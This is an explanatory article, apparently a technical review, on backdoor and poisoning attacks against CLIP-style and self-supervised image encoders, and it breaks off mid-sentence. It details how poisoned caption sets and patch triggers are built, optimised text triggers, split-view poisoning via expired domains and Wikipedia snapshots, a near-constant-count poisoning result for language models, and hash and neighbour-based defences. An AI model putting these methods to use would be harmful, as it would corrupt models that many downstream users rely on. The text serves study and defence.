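# Backdoors in self-supervised, contrastive and vision-language models

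## How these models are trained and reused

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose in advance, such as a small patch, a pattern of pixels, a word, or some combination of these. Without the trigger the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Early work on backdoors in vision dealt with classifiers that learn from labelled pictures. An image encoder instead turns a picture into a list of numbers, which another system then interprets. A few organisations train large encoders on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, mostly from the web, and publish the weights. Other people then build classifiers, search systems and chat assistants on top of them. A backdoor in the encoder can affect all of these systems, including those whose builders never touched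 the corrupted data.

### Embeddings and similarity

The list of numbers that an encoder produces for an image or a piece of text is its embedding. A few hundred to a few thousand numbers is common. No single number needs to have a readable meaning. What matters is which embeddings point in similar directions, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

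The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It lies between −1 and 1. For example, it is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles.

### Training on pairs

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without human labels, on a task made from the data itself. In contrastive learning, the task is to match items that belong together. Training moves the embeddings of a matching pair closer together and usually moves the embeddings of other items further away. The methods differ mainly in where they get the matching pairs.

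One way to get matching pairs is augmentation, where a random crop, flip or colour change gives a second view of the same image. SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two views of each image in a batch of N. The two views of one image form the matching pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives. A batch of 8,192 images therefore gives 16,382 negatives for every pair. The choice of augmentations matters a great deal. With any single augmentation, the network could match views almost perfectly and still learn poor embeddings. Chen and colleagues suspect that, with cropping alone, the network matches views by colour, because two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution and a colour histogram is enough to match them. Distorting the colours as well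 as cropping removes this shortcut. The encoder learns whatever the two views have in common, even if a person would not call it the content of the picture.

MoCo, a slightly older method introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), takes its negatives from a queue of embeddings from recent batches. The number of negatives therefore does not depend on how many images fit in memory at once. A second copy of the encoder computes the queued embeddings. Its weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first encoder's weights, which keeps old and new embeddings comparable.

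SimCLR, MoCo and CLIP all minimise some version of one loss, InfoNCE, which takes its name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For one matching pair and K negatives it is

$$\mathrm{loss}(u,v)=-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{u\cdot n_j/\tau}}$$

Here *u* is the embedding of one view, *v* is the embedding of its match, and *n₁* to *n_K* are the embeddings of the negatives. The match and the negatives together are the candidates. Every embedding has length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The numerator grows as *u* and *v* move closer together. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all candidates, so the fraction is the match's share of the total, between 0 and 1. Training can raise that share by bringing the match closer to *u* or by pushing the negatives away. The loss is the negative logarithm of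 the share, so it approaches 0 as the share approaches 1. If all candidates are equally similar to *u*, the loss is log(K + 1), the same as for a classifier guessing uniformly among K + 1 classes.

The temperature τ controls how much a small lead in similarity increases a candidate's weight. A lead of 0.1 multiplies the weight by about 4 at τ = 0.07, the value used in MoCo, and by about 22,000 at τ = 0.01.

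Pushing embeddings apart prevents collapse, in which an encoder gives every image the same embedding and so matches all pairs perfectly but is useless. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) showed that training can avoid collapse without any negatives. In its method, BYOL, an "online" network sees one view of an image and predicts the embedding that a "target" network gives to the other view. Training directly updates only the online network, and the target's weights are a moving average of the online network's weights. The loss does not rule out collapse, but it did not happen in their experiments. Grill and colleagues only hypothesize that the extra prediction step and the slowly changing target help prevent it. BYOL still aligns two views of one image, and researchers who study backdoors usually group it with SimCLR and MoCo.

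Captions are the other source of pairs. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length, so images and text can be compared directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes 32,768 image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, over a billion combinations. The InfoNCE loss trains the network to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image. The only augmentation is a random square crop. The captions come with the images, but no human reviews this data before training, a point Carlini and Terzis (2021) stress in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first study to poison a model of this kind.

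Masked autoencoders learn from a single image at a time. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches and hide 75% of them at random. The encoder receives only the visible patches, and a small second network, the decoder, reconstructs the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. After training, they discard the decoder. The method needs no augmentation beyond cropping, and adding colour changes makes the results slightly worse. Because training does not match pairs or push non-matching examples apart, an attack that works through pair matching does not carry over without changes.

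### Four kinds of reuse

**Zero-shot classification** labels an image by the class description whose text embedding lies closest to it. The builder writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and runs the sentences through the text encoder once. A new image then gets a score against each sentence. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, write this CLIP score as

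$$s(x,t)=\gamma\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_V(x),f_T(t)\big)$$

where *f_V* and *f_T* are the image and text encoders and γ is a scaling factor that CLIP learns in training. It plays the part of 1/τ in the loss, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, turns them into probabilities. With this procedure CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

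Because similarities are scaled up before the softmax, a small change in them can reverse a confident prediction. In an invented example, a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to "A photo of a dog" and 0.22 to "A photo of a cat". Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 28 and 22. The softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 99.8%. Now suppose a trigger on the photograph shifts the image's embedding, changing each similarity by less than 0.1, to 0.20 and 0.31. The scores become 20 and 31, and the probability of "cat" rises above 99.99%, even though the two sentences, their embeddings and the softmax are the same as before.

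**A linear probe** is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder, whose weights do not change during the training. It needs labelled images for the new task but no text encoder. It is usually more accurate than zero-shot classification, which scored 10 to 25 points lower on most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tested. Training the probe on clean labels does not protect against a backdoor in the encoder. If the trigger moves any picture's embedding into the region for traffic signs, for example, a probe that has learned that region correctly will classify the picture as a traffic sign.

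**Retrieval** needs no classifier. A search system computes the embeddings of its whole collection in advance, embeds the query, and returns the nearest items. Text queries use the CLIP score, while image queries need only the image encoder. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) compares a dozen published vision models for image-query retrieval. An attacker would aim to push a chosen item up the ranking, or to make a triggered query return it.

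Some of these uses take only the image embedding, while others take the text embedding or the combined score. Xiang and colleagues found that the same backdoored CLIP model can be fully exposed to the attack in one use and nearly harmless in another.

**Supplying the vision part of a multimodal assistant** is the most recent kind of reuse. Such an assistant is a language model that receives image embeddings and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose design many later systems followed. CLIP's image encoder produces an embedding for each region of the picture, and a single trainable matrix converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions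 and answers. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so a backdoored encoder would produce the same embeddings for a triggered image inside the finished assistant as it did before.

Practice has since become more varied. Researchers still commonly freeze the encoder when building test systems. For example, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined 70 frozen encoders with three language models. But according to Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, many developers now continue training the encoder along with the language model, and a few recent models train their encoder from scratch or do without one. In their experiments, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computation. If training from scratch becomes widespread,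 tampered downloads will matter less for assistants, but poisoned training data will matter as much as before.

Most multimodal models still start from a pretrained encoder, and Brown and colleagues name SigLIP 2, a descendant of CLIP, as a common choice. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports training on 40 billion examples from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion web images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. Alt-texts are the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. The SigLIP line modifies the InfoNCE loss above. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) notes that SigLIP replaced the softmax with a sigmoid loss, which judges each image-text pair on its own as a match or a mismatch. Training still pulls matches together and pushes mismatches apart.

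DINOv3 is a widely used encoder trained on images alone. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network, a scheme related to BYOL. The training set holds 1.689 billion images which, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), come from public Instagram posts. The developers selected among these images to improve the embeddings, not to screen out an attacker's pictures, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports better results from the selected images than from raw ones.

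### What an attacker can do, and how to measure it

In targeted poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misreads one particular input, with no trigger on it, at test time. A backdoor makes the model misread any input that carries the trigger. Both attacks can start from poisoned data. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered.

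Nearly every experiment uses two measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants to keep this unchanged, since a drop would reveal the tampering. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and trained an encoder on it with SimCLR. The attack success rate was 98.3% and clean accuracy was 82.1%. On a harder set with 100 classes, the attack success rate was 42.4% and clean accuracy was 47.8%. A success rate needs to be compared with the rate for a model without a backdoor, which will put about one picture in ten into the target class when there are ten classes. Xiang and colleagues measured 9.9% for a clean CLIP.

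In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker pastes a trigger on some training pictures and gives them the wrong label. Li and colleagues point out that this does not transfer directly to self-supervised training, which has no labels to falsify. The attacker has to influence the embedding instead, and can do so from three positions.

The weakest attacker **supplies training data**, putting pictures, with or without captions, where a dataset builder will collect them. Carlini and Terzis assume that such an attacker controls a very small part of the data and has no control over how anyone later uses the model. They estimate that, at the poisoning rates of earlier attacks on labelled data, the attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's training set. They consider this unrealistic, so the attack has to work with far fewer. Someone who contributes examples to an assistant's instruction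 data is in much the same position.

An attacker who **releases an encoder** has far more control. They can take a clean public encoder, adjust its weights so that triggered images map to a chosen embedding while other images keep their original embeddings, and upload the result. They don't need to fool a dataset builder, but the victim has to download the tampered copy. Substituting it for a clean encoder is easy. SigLIP 2, for instance, kept its predecessor's architecture so that users could swap in the new weights, and they could swap in a tampered copy the same way.

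In the third position, the attacker **releases a small adaptation** of a model that the victim already has. In prompt learning, a user adapts CLIP by training a few context vectors to replace a hand-written class description, without changing either encoder. The file is tiny and easy to share. If the attacker trained those vectors together with a trigger, the victim can load them into a genuine copy of CLIP and still end up with a backdoored classifier. Checking the encoder's weights against the official release would not reveal the backdoor, because the attack leaves those weights unchanged.

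## Poisoning CLIP with a few hundred captioned images

Carlini and Terzis assumed that an attacker could get some captioned images into CLIP's training set, and measured how many it takes to corrupt the model.

### Building the poison set

In their targeted attack, the attacker picks one image *x′*, say a photograph of a dog, and a false label for it, say "basketball". The poison set pairs this one image with many captions about basketball:

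$$P=\{(x',c)\;:\;c\in C\}$$

Here *C* is the caption set, and its size determines the number of poisoned pairs. Captions were collected in two ways. The first was to search the training data for every caption containing the word "basketball". This returns some poor matches, such as a caption about a hoop with no net outside a rural home, but most are good enough. The second was to use the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball". This assumes that the attacker knows roughly how the victim will word the class descriptions. Dataset builders often delete exact duplicates, which would remove most copies of *x′*, but adding faint noise to each copy prevents this without weakening the attack.

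For the backdoor, the attacker uses a different image in each pair and pastes the same patch *b* on all of them:

$$P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\;c)\;:\;c\in C\}$$

The patch is a 16 × 16 checkerboard on a 224 × 224 image, about 0.5% of the area. The image-caption pairs now share only the patch in the images and the label in the captions. For this attack, the captions came only from the training data, not from the templates. Researchers still build their test sets this way. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), a paper on defences, is one example.

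### Which encoder learns the false match

In a labelled dataset, the label is a fixed answer. If an attacker labels a dog as a basketball, training can only reduce the loss by changing how the network reads the picture. CLIP has two networks, and for a poisoned pair the loss depends on

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f_V(x'),f_T(c)\big)$$

Training can raise this similarity by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the image's, or both. Only moving the image's embedding helps the attacker. If only the caption's embedding moves, the dog image's embedding stays close to that of "a photo of a dog", and a zero-shot classifier still labels the image correctly.

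The varied captions are meant to prevent this. With a hundred different captions for one image, the text encoder would have to move a hundred embeddings to satisfy the loss, while the image encoder has to move only one, which should be easier to learn. Many of the captions also resemble those of real basketball pictures, and training on those pictures holds their embeddings in place. Carlini and Terzis did not test this argument by repeating the attack with a single caption. Some indirect evidence for it came four years later, from an attack on the captions themselves.

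### How often the attacks worked

They trained on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million captioned web images, and on a 15-million-image subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network and CLIP's default in the code they used. Training one model took about 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and 600 on YFCC. They could test several targeted attacks in the same model, so 32 models were enough for that experiment. A model could hold only one backdoor, so they trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours in total.

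Poisoning three of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions made the model assign the target image to the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000, in 40% of attempts. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which mixes labelled and unlabelled data, needed a poisoning rate a thousand times higher. On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. With 32 models, these percentages have standard errors of seven to nine points, so the gap between the two datasets could be partly due to chance. The backdoor needed more poisoned pairs, and with 300, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, its attack success rate in zero-shot classification was about 50%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy.

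Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated both attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.01% on the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that they could still download. Both attacks had a 100% success rate, but the setup made them easier. The target was always "banana", a common word in the captions, and the backdoor's false captions followed the same kind of template as the zero-shot test. Success also depended on the architecture. For a vision transformer, the type of network now usual in these encoders, a coarse search for the lowest workable poisoning rate gave 0.1% for the patch, ten times the rate used for the ResNet-50.

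All of these victim models are weak compared with the ones people download. The models Huang and colleagues trained scored 15% to 17% on ImageNet, while the original CLIP scored 76.2%.

### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models to estimate one percentage was too expensive for testing variations of the attack. Carlini and Terzis therefore switched to a measure that varies less from model to model, the backdoor z-score. It compares how similar two random images *u* and *v* are with the patch and without it:

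$$z=\frac{\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f_V(u\oplus b),f_V(v\oplus b)\big)-\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f_V(u),f_V(v)\big)}{\mathrm{sd}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f_V(u),f_V(v)\big)}$$

In a model with 0.01% poison, ordinary pairs of images had a similarity of about 0.1 and triggered pairs had 0.78. That is a z-score of about 5, so the standard deviation must be near 0.14. (The formula in the paper divides by the variance, which would give about 37. The values it reports only fit the standard deviation.)

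The z-score is used as a stand-in for attack success because, on ImageNet, the chance that two images get the same label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. If the encoder gives all triggered images similar embeddings, they will probably get the same label. But the formula doesn't include the target class. A high z-score shows that the triggered images' embeddings are close together, and the attacker also needs those images to get the target label.

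This may bear on an odd result from the main experiment. In the targeted attack, a linear probe trained on 50,000 ImageNet pictures was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was, but with the backdoor, zero-shot classification could be vulnerable when the probe was not. The difference might arise because a zero-shot classifier draws its class boundaries from sentences, while a probe draws them from pictures. Triggered images could therefore gather near the sentence "a photo of a basketball" but lie outside the region where real basketball pictures fall. However, this explanation should apply to the targeted attack as well. Carlini and Terzis left the question open, and the gap did not appear when Xiang and colleagues re-tested the attack in 2026 on a model that started from OpenAI's weights.

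### Patch placement, patch size and model size

Eight models per setting were enough to compare attacks by z-score. The first comparison was between putting the patch in a fixed corner and putting it at random positions. With 75 poisoned pairs, the fixed corner was easier to learn, as expected, and its z-score was 2.5 against almost zero for random positions. Above about 300 pairs, random positions worked better. More poison barely improved the fixed-corner attack, while the random-position attack became much stronger and worked wherever the patch appeared at test time. The main experiment's 50% result came from a fixed corner, so it probably understates what an attacker could do with 1,500 pairs.

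The attack failed with a 2 × 2 patch, began to work with a 4 × 4 patch, and worked significantly better with a 16 × 16 patch. Larger patches brought no clear gain, and a 32 × 32 patch may have been slightly worse.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger. With 5 million parameters, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The encoders in use today are much larger, and this trend gives no reason to expect their size to protect them.

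### Count or fraction

If an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data rather than a certain number of pairs, a bigger training set is itself a defence. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to train on more data, so they tested this by shrinking the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed almost constant from 50,000 training examples to 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, it remained steady up to a million examples, then fell at two and three million.

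They infer that once the model has trained on the poison often enough to pass a threshold, more clean data does not weaken the attack. The first series shows that a sixty-fold dilution need not matter, but it stops too early to show that dilution never matters. The 75-pair attack was still strong at a rate of 0.0075% and had weakened at 0.00375%. The 300-pair attack was not tested below 0.01%, and reaching 0.00375% would have required a dataset of 8 million pairs. So the results are equally consistent with a minimum count of somewhere between 75 and 300 pairs at this scale and with a minimum share of around 0.005%.

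The targeted attack was tested on 15 million examples, but the evidence from that test is mixed. Fifteen poisoned pairs in YFCC succeeded half as often as three in Conceptual Captions, even though they made up the same share of the dataset. That is hard to explain if only the number of poisoned pairs matters, unless YFCC is harder to poison.

### Poisoning the captions

Both 2021 attacks target the image encoder and use captions with little refinement. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the images unchanged and manipulates the text. It writes better false captions for targeted poisoning, and it plants triggers in the text so that a search query containing the trigger returns images the attacker chose.

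A caption found by keyword usually describes other things too. In one of their examples, people watch zebras from the deck of a tent, and the mentions of the people and the tent pull the caption's embedding away from "zebra". A caption about striped zebras on grassland is better poison because even its background suggests the target class.

A selector finds such captions automatically. It takes each caption of the target class and deletes up to a set number of words, in every combination. Among the shortened versions *s*, it looks for the one that describes the background, meaning that it still matches the caption's own picture *x* but no longer resembles the class:

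$$s^*=\arg\max_s\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_T(s),f_V(x)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f_T(s),Z\big)\Big]$$

The class is represented by *Z*, the average embedding of many template sentences about it. The selector then ranks the full captions by how close their backgrounds *s\** are to *Z*, which puts the caption with the grassland background above the one with the tent.

In a corpus of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions to choose from, so an "augmenter" writes new ones. It adds a fraction of the picture's embedding to the caption's embedding, decodes the result into several candidate sentences, and keeps those that share the fewest words with the captions it already has. The new captions go back to the selector for another round. The attacker runs all of this on a public copy of CLIP and needs no access to the victim's model.

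For the text backdoor, the attacker pairs pictures of the target class, boats in the experiments, with captions about other things and puts the trigger at the end of each caption. This swaps the roles of image and text in the 2021 construction. The triggers were the rare word "zx" and the sentence "Please return high-quality results." Hit@1, the share of triggered captions for which the top search result is a boat, was 0.38% for a clean model.

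| Attack | Training data | Comparison method | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning, success rate | Conceptual Captions | 62.50% | 95.83% |
| Targeted poisoning, success rate | YFCC | 66.67% | 91.67% |
| Word trigger, Hit@1 | Conceptual Captions | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| Word trigger, Hit@1 | YFCC | 50.47% | 70.62% |
| Sentence trigger, Hit@1 | Conceptual Captions | 64.41% | 98.68% |
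| Sentence trigger, Hit@1 | YFCC | 67.04% | 79.10% |

Targeted poisoning is compared with mmPoison, an earlier attack that reuses existing captions. The baseline for the triggers is the same attack with randomly chosen captions. This baseline ranked a boat first half to three quarters of the time, so most of the vulnerability exists without any optimisation.

The percentages are less exact than they look because Yao and colleagues attacked only 24 target images, with 35 captions each. The 95.83% success rate means 23 of the 24 images, and mmPoison's 62.5% means 15. The victim models were ResNet-50s trained for ten epochs on a million pairs from each dataset, and every backdoor result is for a single class, "boat". Three published defences lowered the success rates but didn't stop the attack. The attack did less well when Xiang and colleagues re-tested it, with the target among the first five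 results in at most 21.5% of cases.

One ablation bears on which encoder learns the false match. The attack succeeded on 18 of the 24 images when the augmenter wrote captions with an ordinary search procedure, which tends to produce near-copies. It succeeded on 20 with a procedure that favours variety, and on 23 with the filter against shared words added. This is consistent with varied captions making the image embedding easier to move than the text embeddings, but more varied captions may also just cover the class better.

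### The scale of today's training sets

The attacks so far used training sets of between 50,000 and 15 million pairs. Huang and colleagues also trained poisoned models on about 12 million pairs to test a method for detecting the poison. Today's training sets are far larger, and Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used 100 billion pairs in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. If an attacker must poison 0.01% of the pairs whatever the size of the training set, that would mean 40,000 pairs for the original CLIP's 400 million and a million for the 10 billion images used to train *SigLIP 2*. If the number needed stays constant instead, 300 pairs would be enough for either.

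Two later findings suggest that a attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. When Yao and colleagues enlarged the dataset at a fixed poisoning rate, success rose because the number of poisoned pairs grew too, and then levelled off. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, including documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

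This result may not carry over to CLIP, because a language model learns the gibberish directly, as the next words to predict, while a contrastive model has to learn a match between two embeddings, in competition with everything else in the batch. Larger training runs also repeat the data less. The 2021 experiments went through the data 30 times in batches of 1,024, so with 300 poisoned pairs about one batch in ten contained one. *SigLIP 2* used each image only about four times, in batches of some 32,000, so 300 poisoned pairs would appear in roughly one batch in a thousand. The largest run by Wang and colleagues used each pair once. Those models also train with the sigmoid loss, while the poisoning experiments used CLIP's softmax version. All of the CLIP poisoning experiments used datasets less than 1/25 the size of even CLIP's original training set, so it is unclear whether a backdoor that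 needs 300 pairs in a dataset of 3 million would need more in one of 10 billion.

A publicly available model may have acquired a backdoor from repeated images in its training data. In Conceptual Captions, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, about a birthday cake with candles in the shape of numbers. Nobody seems to have planted them. The researchers then searched for patterns that would act as triggers and recovered a birthday-cake patch from their own model and another from a public model trained on the 12-million set by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The second patch succeeded 98.92% of the time when pasted on ImageNet pictures. An optimised patch can fool a clean model too, so the success rate alone does not prove that the repeated pictures created a backdoor.

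## Getting poisoned images into web-scale datasets

In the experiments above, the attacker's pairs were in the training set from the start, but a real attacker has to get them there. An attacker who posted captioned pictures on a website wouldn't know whether a crawler had collected them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to be sure that poisoned images get into a dataset, and measured how much of ten published datasets an outsider could have changed.

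### Datasets made of links

The maintainers of most large public image-text datasets publish only a list of image URLs and captions, because storing hundreds of terabytes of images is expensive and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the maintainer first saw them, and a site can serve a different image at the same URL by then. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap, because the maintainer and the later user see different versions of the data.

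Domain names are leased, so when a site's owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner controls what every address on that domain returns, including the addresses listed in the dataset. They don't need to know when someone will download the images, because every later download gets their version. They can't change the captions, which are stored in the dataset itself.

Seven of the ten datasets hold captioned pictures. The other three, which are older, hold faces, mostly of celebrities. Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as expired if all four lookups in May and August 2022 showed that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains already held by resellers. The table lists the captioned datasets, and its last column is a lower bound. LAION is a non-profit research organisation.

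| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |

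For the face datasets, $1,000 bought control of between 0.17% and 0.61% of the images. (The text of the paper gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for all ten datasets, which does not quite match its table.) Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 at 2023 prices. At these prices an attacker can afford the poison whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of pairs or a fixed share of the dataset. In LAION-2B-en, 0.01% is about 230,000 images.

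Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released during the study, the domains hosting 0.1% of its images could be bought that same day for under $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains they collected early on to expire.

### What happened on the purchased domains

Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request, so they did not poison any data. On the home page, they explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. They logged the requests for twelve months from August 2022 and received about 15 million a month.

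Many of the requests to the purchased domains came from ordinary web crawlers. A computer was counted as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on those domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict rule, people were still downloading Conceptual Captions at least 29 times a month four years after its release, and were downloading LAION-400M at least ten times a month. In all, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The true number is probably higher, since the rule misses anyone who spreads a download over several computers.

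An attacker in this position controls the pictures but not the captions, whereas Carlini and Terzis had assumed control of both. To test whether controlling the pictures is enough, Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target classes, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the class with copies of one unrelated picture. A CLIP model trained on the altered data assigned the picture to the target class in six of the ten cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures, and it rejected nine.

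This test is far closer to real training than the earlier ones, because LAION-400M is about as large as the original CLIP's training set. It also gives some evidence that the share of poisoned pairs matters, not only the count. In 2021, three copies among 3 million pairs succeeded 40% of the time. If only the count mattered, a thousand copies should have done much better than 60%. The comparison is rough because the encoder was a vision transformer and all the results came from one model. The simulation also covered only targeted poisoning, so nobody has yet shown a patch backdoor at this scale.

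The second attack requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its text, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. They estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of the English articles. The attack matters mainly for language models. Wikipedia could prevent most of this poisoning by copying articles in random order, or by delaying each snapshot until editors have reviewed recent changes.

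### Hashes and what they cost

Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image next to its link. A hash is a short string computed from the exact bytes of a file, and changing a single pixel changes it. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The download program can therefore recompute each image's hash and discard any image that does not match.

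When the study began, only two of the ten datasets included hashes of their images. Both were face datasets, and most of the popular download scripts for them ignored the hashes. Carlini and colleagues contacted every maintainer, and six datasets then added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and the four from LAION. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check remained optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

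A good reason to keep the check optional is that a hash changes just as completely when a site resizes, crops or re-encodes a picture as when an attacker replaces it. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the 2018 files. Requiring matching hashes would exclude the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and leave a third of the dataset for training. A perceptual hash, which changes little when a picture changes little, would keep more of them, and COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

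Hash checks also detect only changes made to a picture after its hash was computed, so they don't protect against an attacker who posts poisoned pictures before the crawl.

### How large datasets are distributed now

The largest public datasets still consist of links. CommonPool, which *DataComp* (2023) introduced, lists 12.8 billion captioned images, with a SHA-256 hash for each to guard against poisoning. The links come from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, and many were already dead when the builders collected the images. They tried about 40 billion links and obtained 16.8 billion images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its subsets, half a million of them in October 2024. Each download contains only the list, so users then have to fetch the images themselves.

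LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.5 billion links, to replace one it had withdrawn because some links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 in response to the poisoning study. It compared these hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open the images. The hashes can also keep images replaced since early 2023 out of a new download, but they can't detect images an attacker replaced in the months between LAION compiling the links and computing the hashes.

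Both datasets carry hashes, which protect only users whose download program checks them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises users to discard any image that fails the check and maintainers to revisit their links periodically. Raw web crawls have no earlier trusted copy to compare with, so the guidance suggests accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. A developer who stores the images when first crawling them avoids split-view poisoning, but still collects any poisoned images that were online at the time.

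### Screening pairs by their neighbours

Hashes cannot reveal poison that was in the dataset from the start, so finding it requires an automated search of the millions of pairs. Huang and colleagues found that the poison's rarity makes it easier for a program to find, even though it makes the poison hard for a person to notice.

The detection method first trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data, including the poisoned pairs. It then measures the distance from each image's embedding to its 16th nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. A photograph of a beach usually has other beaches, or captions about beaches, close by. Triggered images have embeddings close to one another and far from everything else. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a triggered image's 16th nearest neighbour is almost certainly clean and far away.

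Some harmless images also lie in sparse regions, so it helps to compare an image with its own neighbours. One such score is the simplified local outlier factor:

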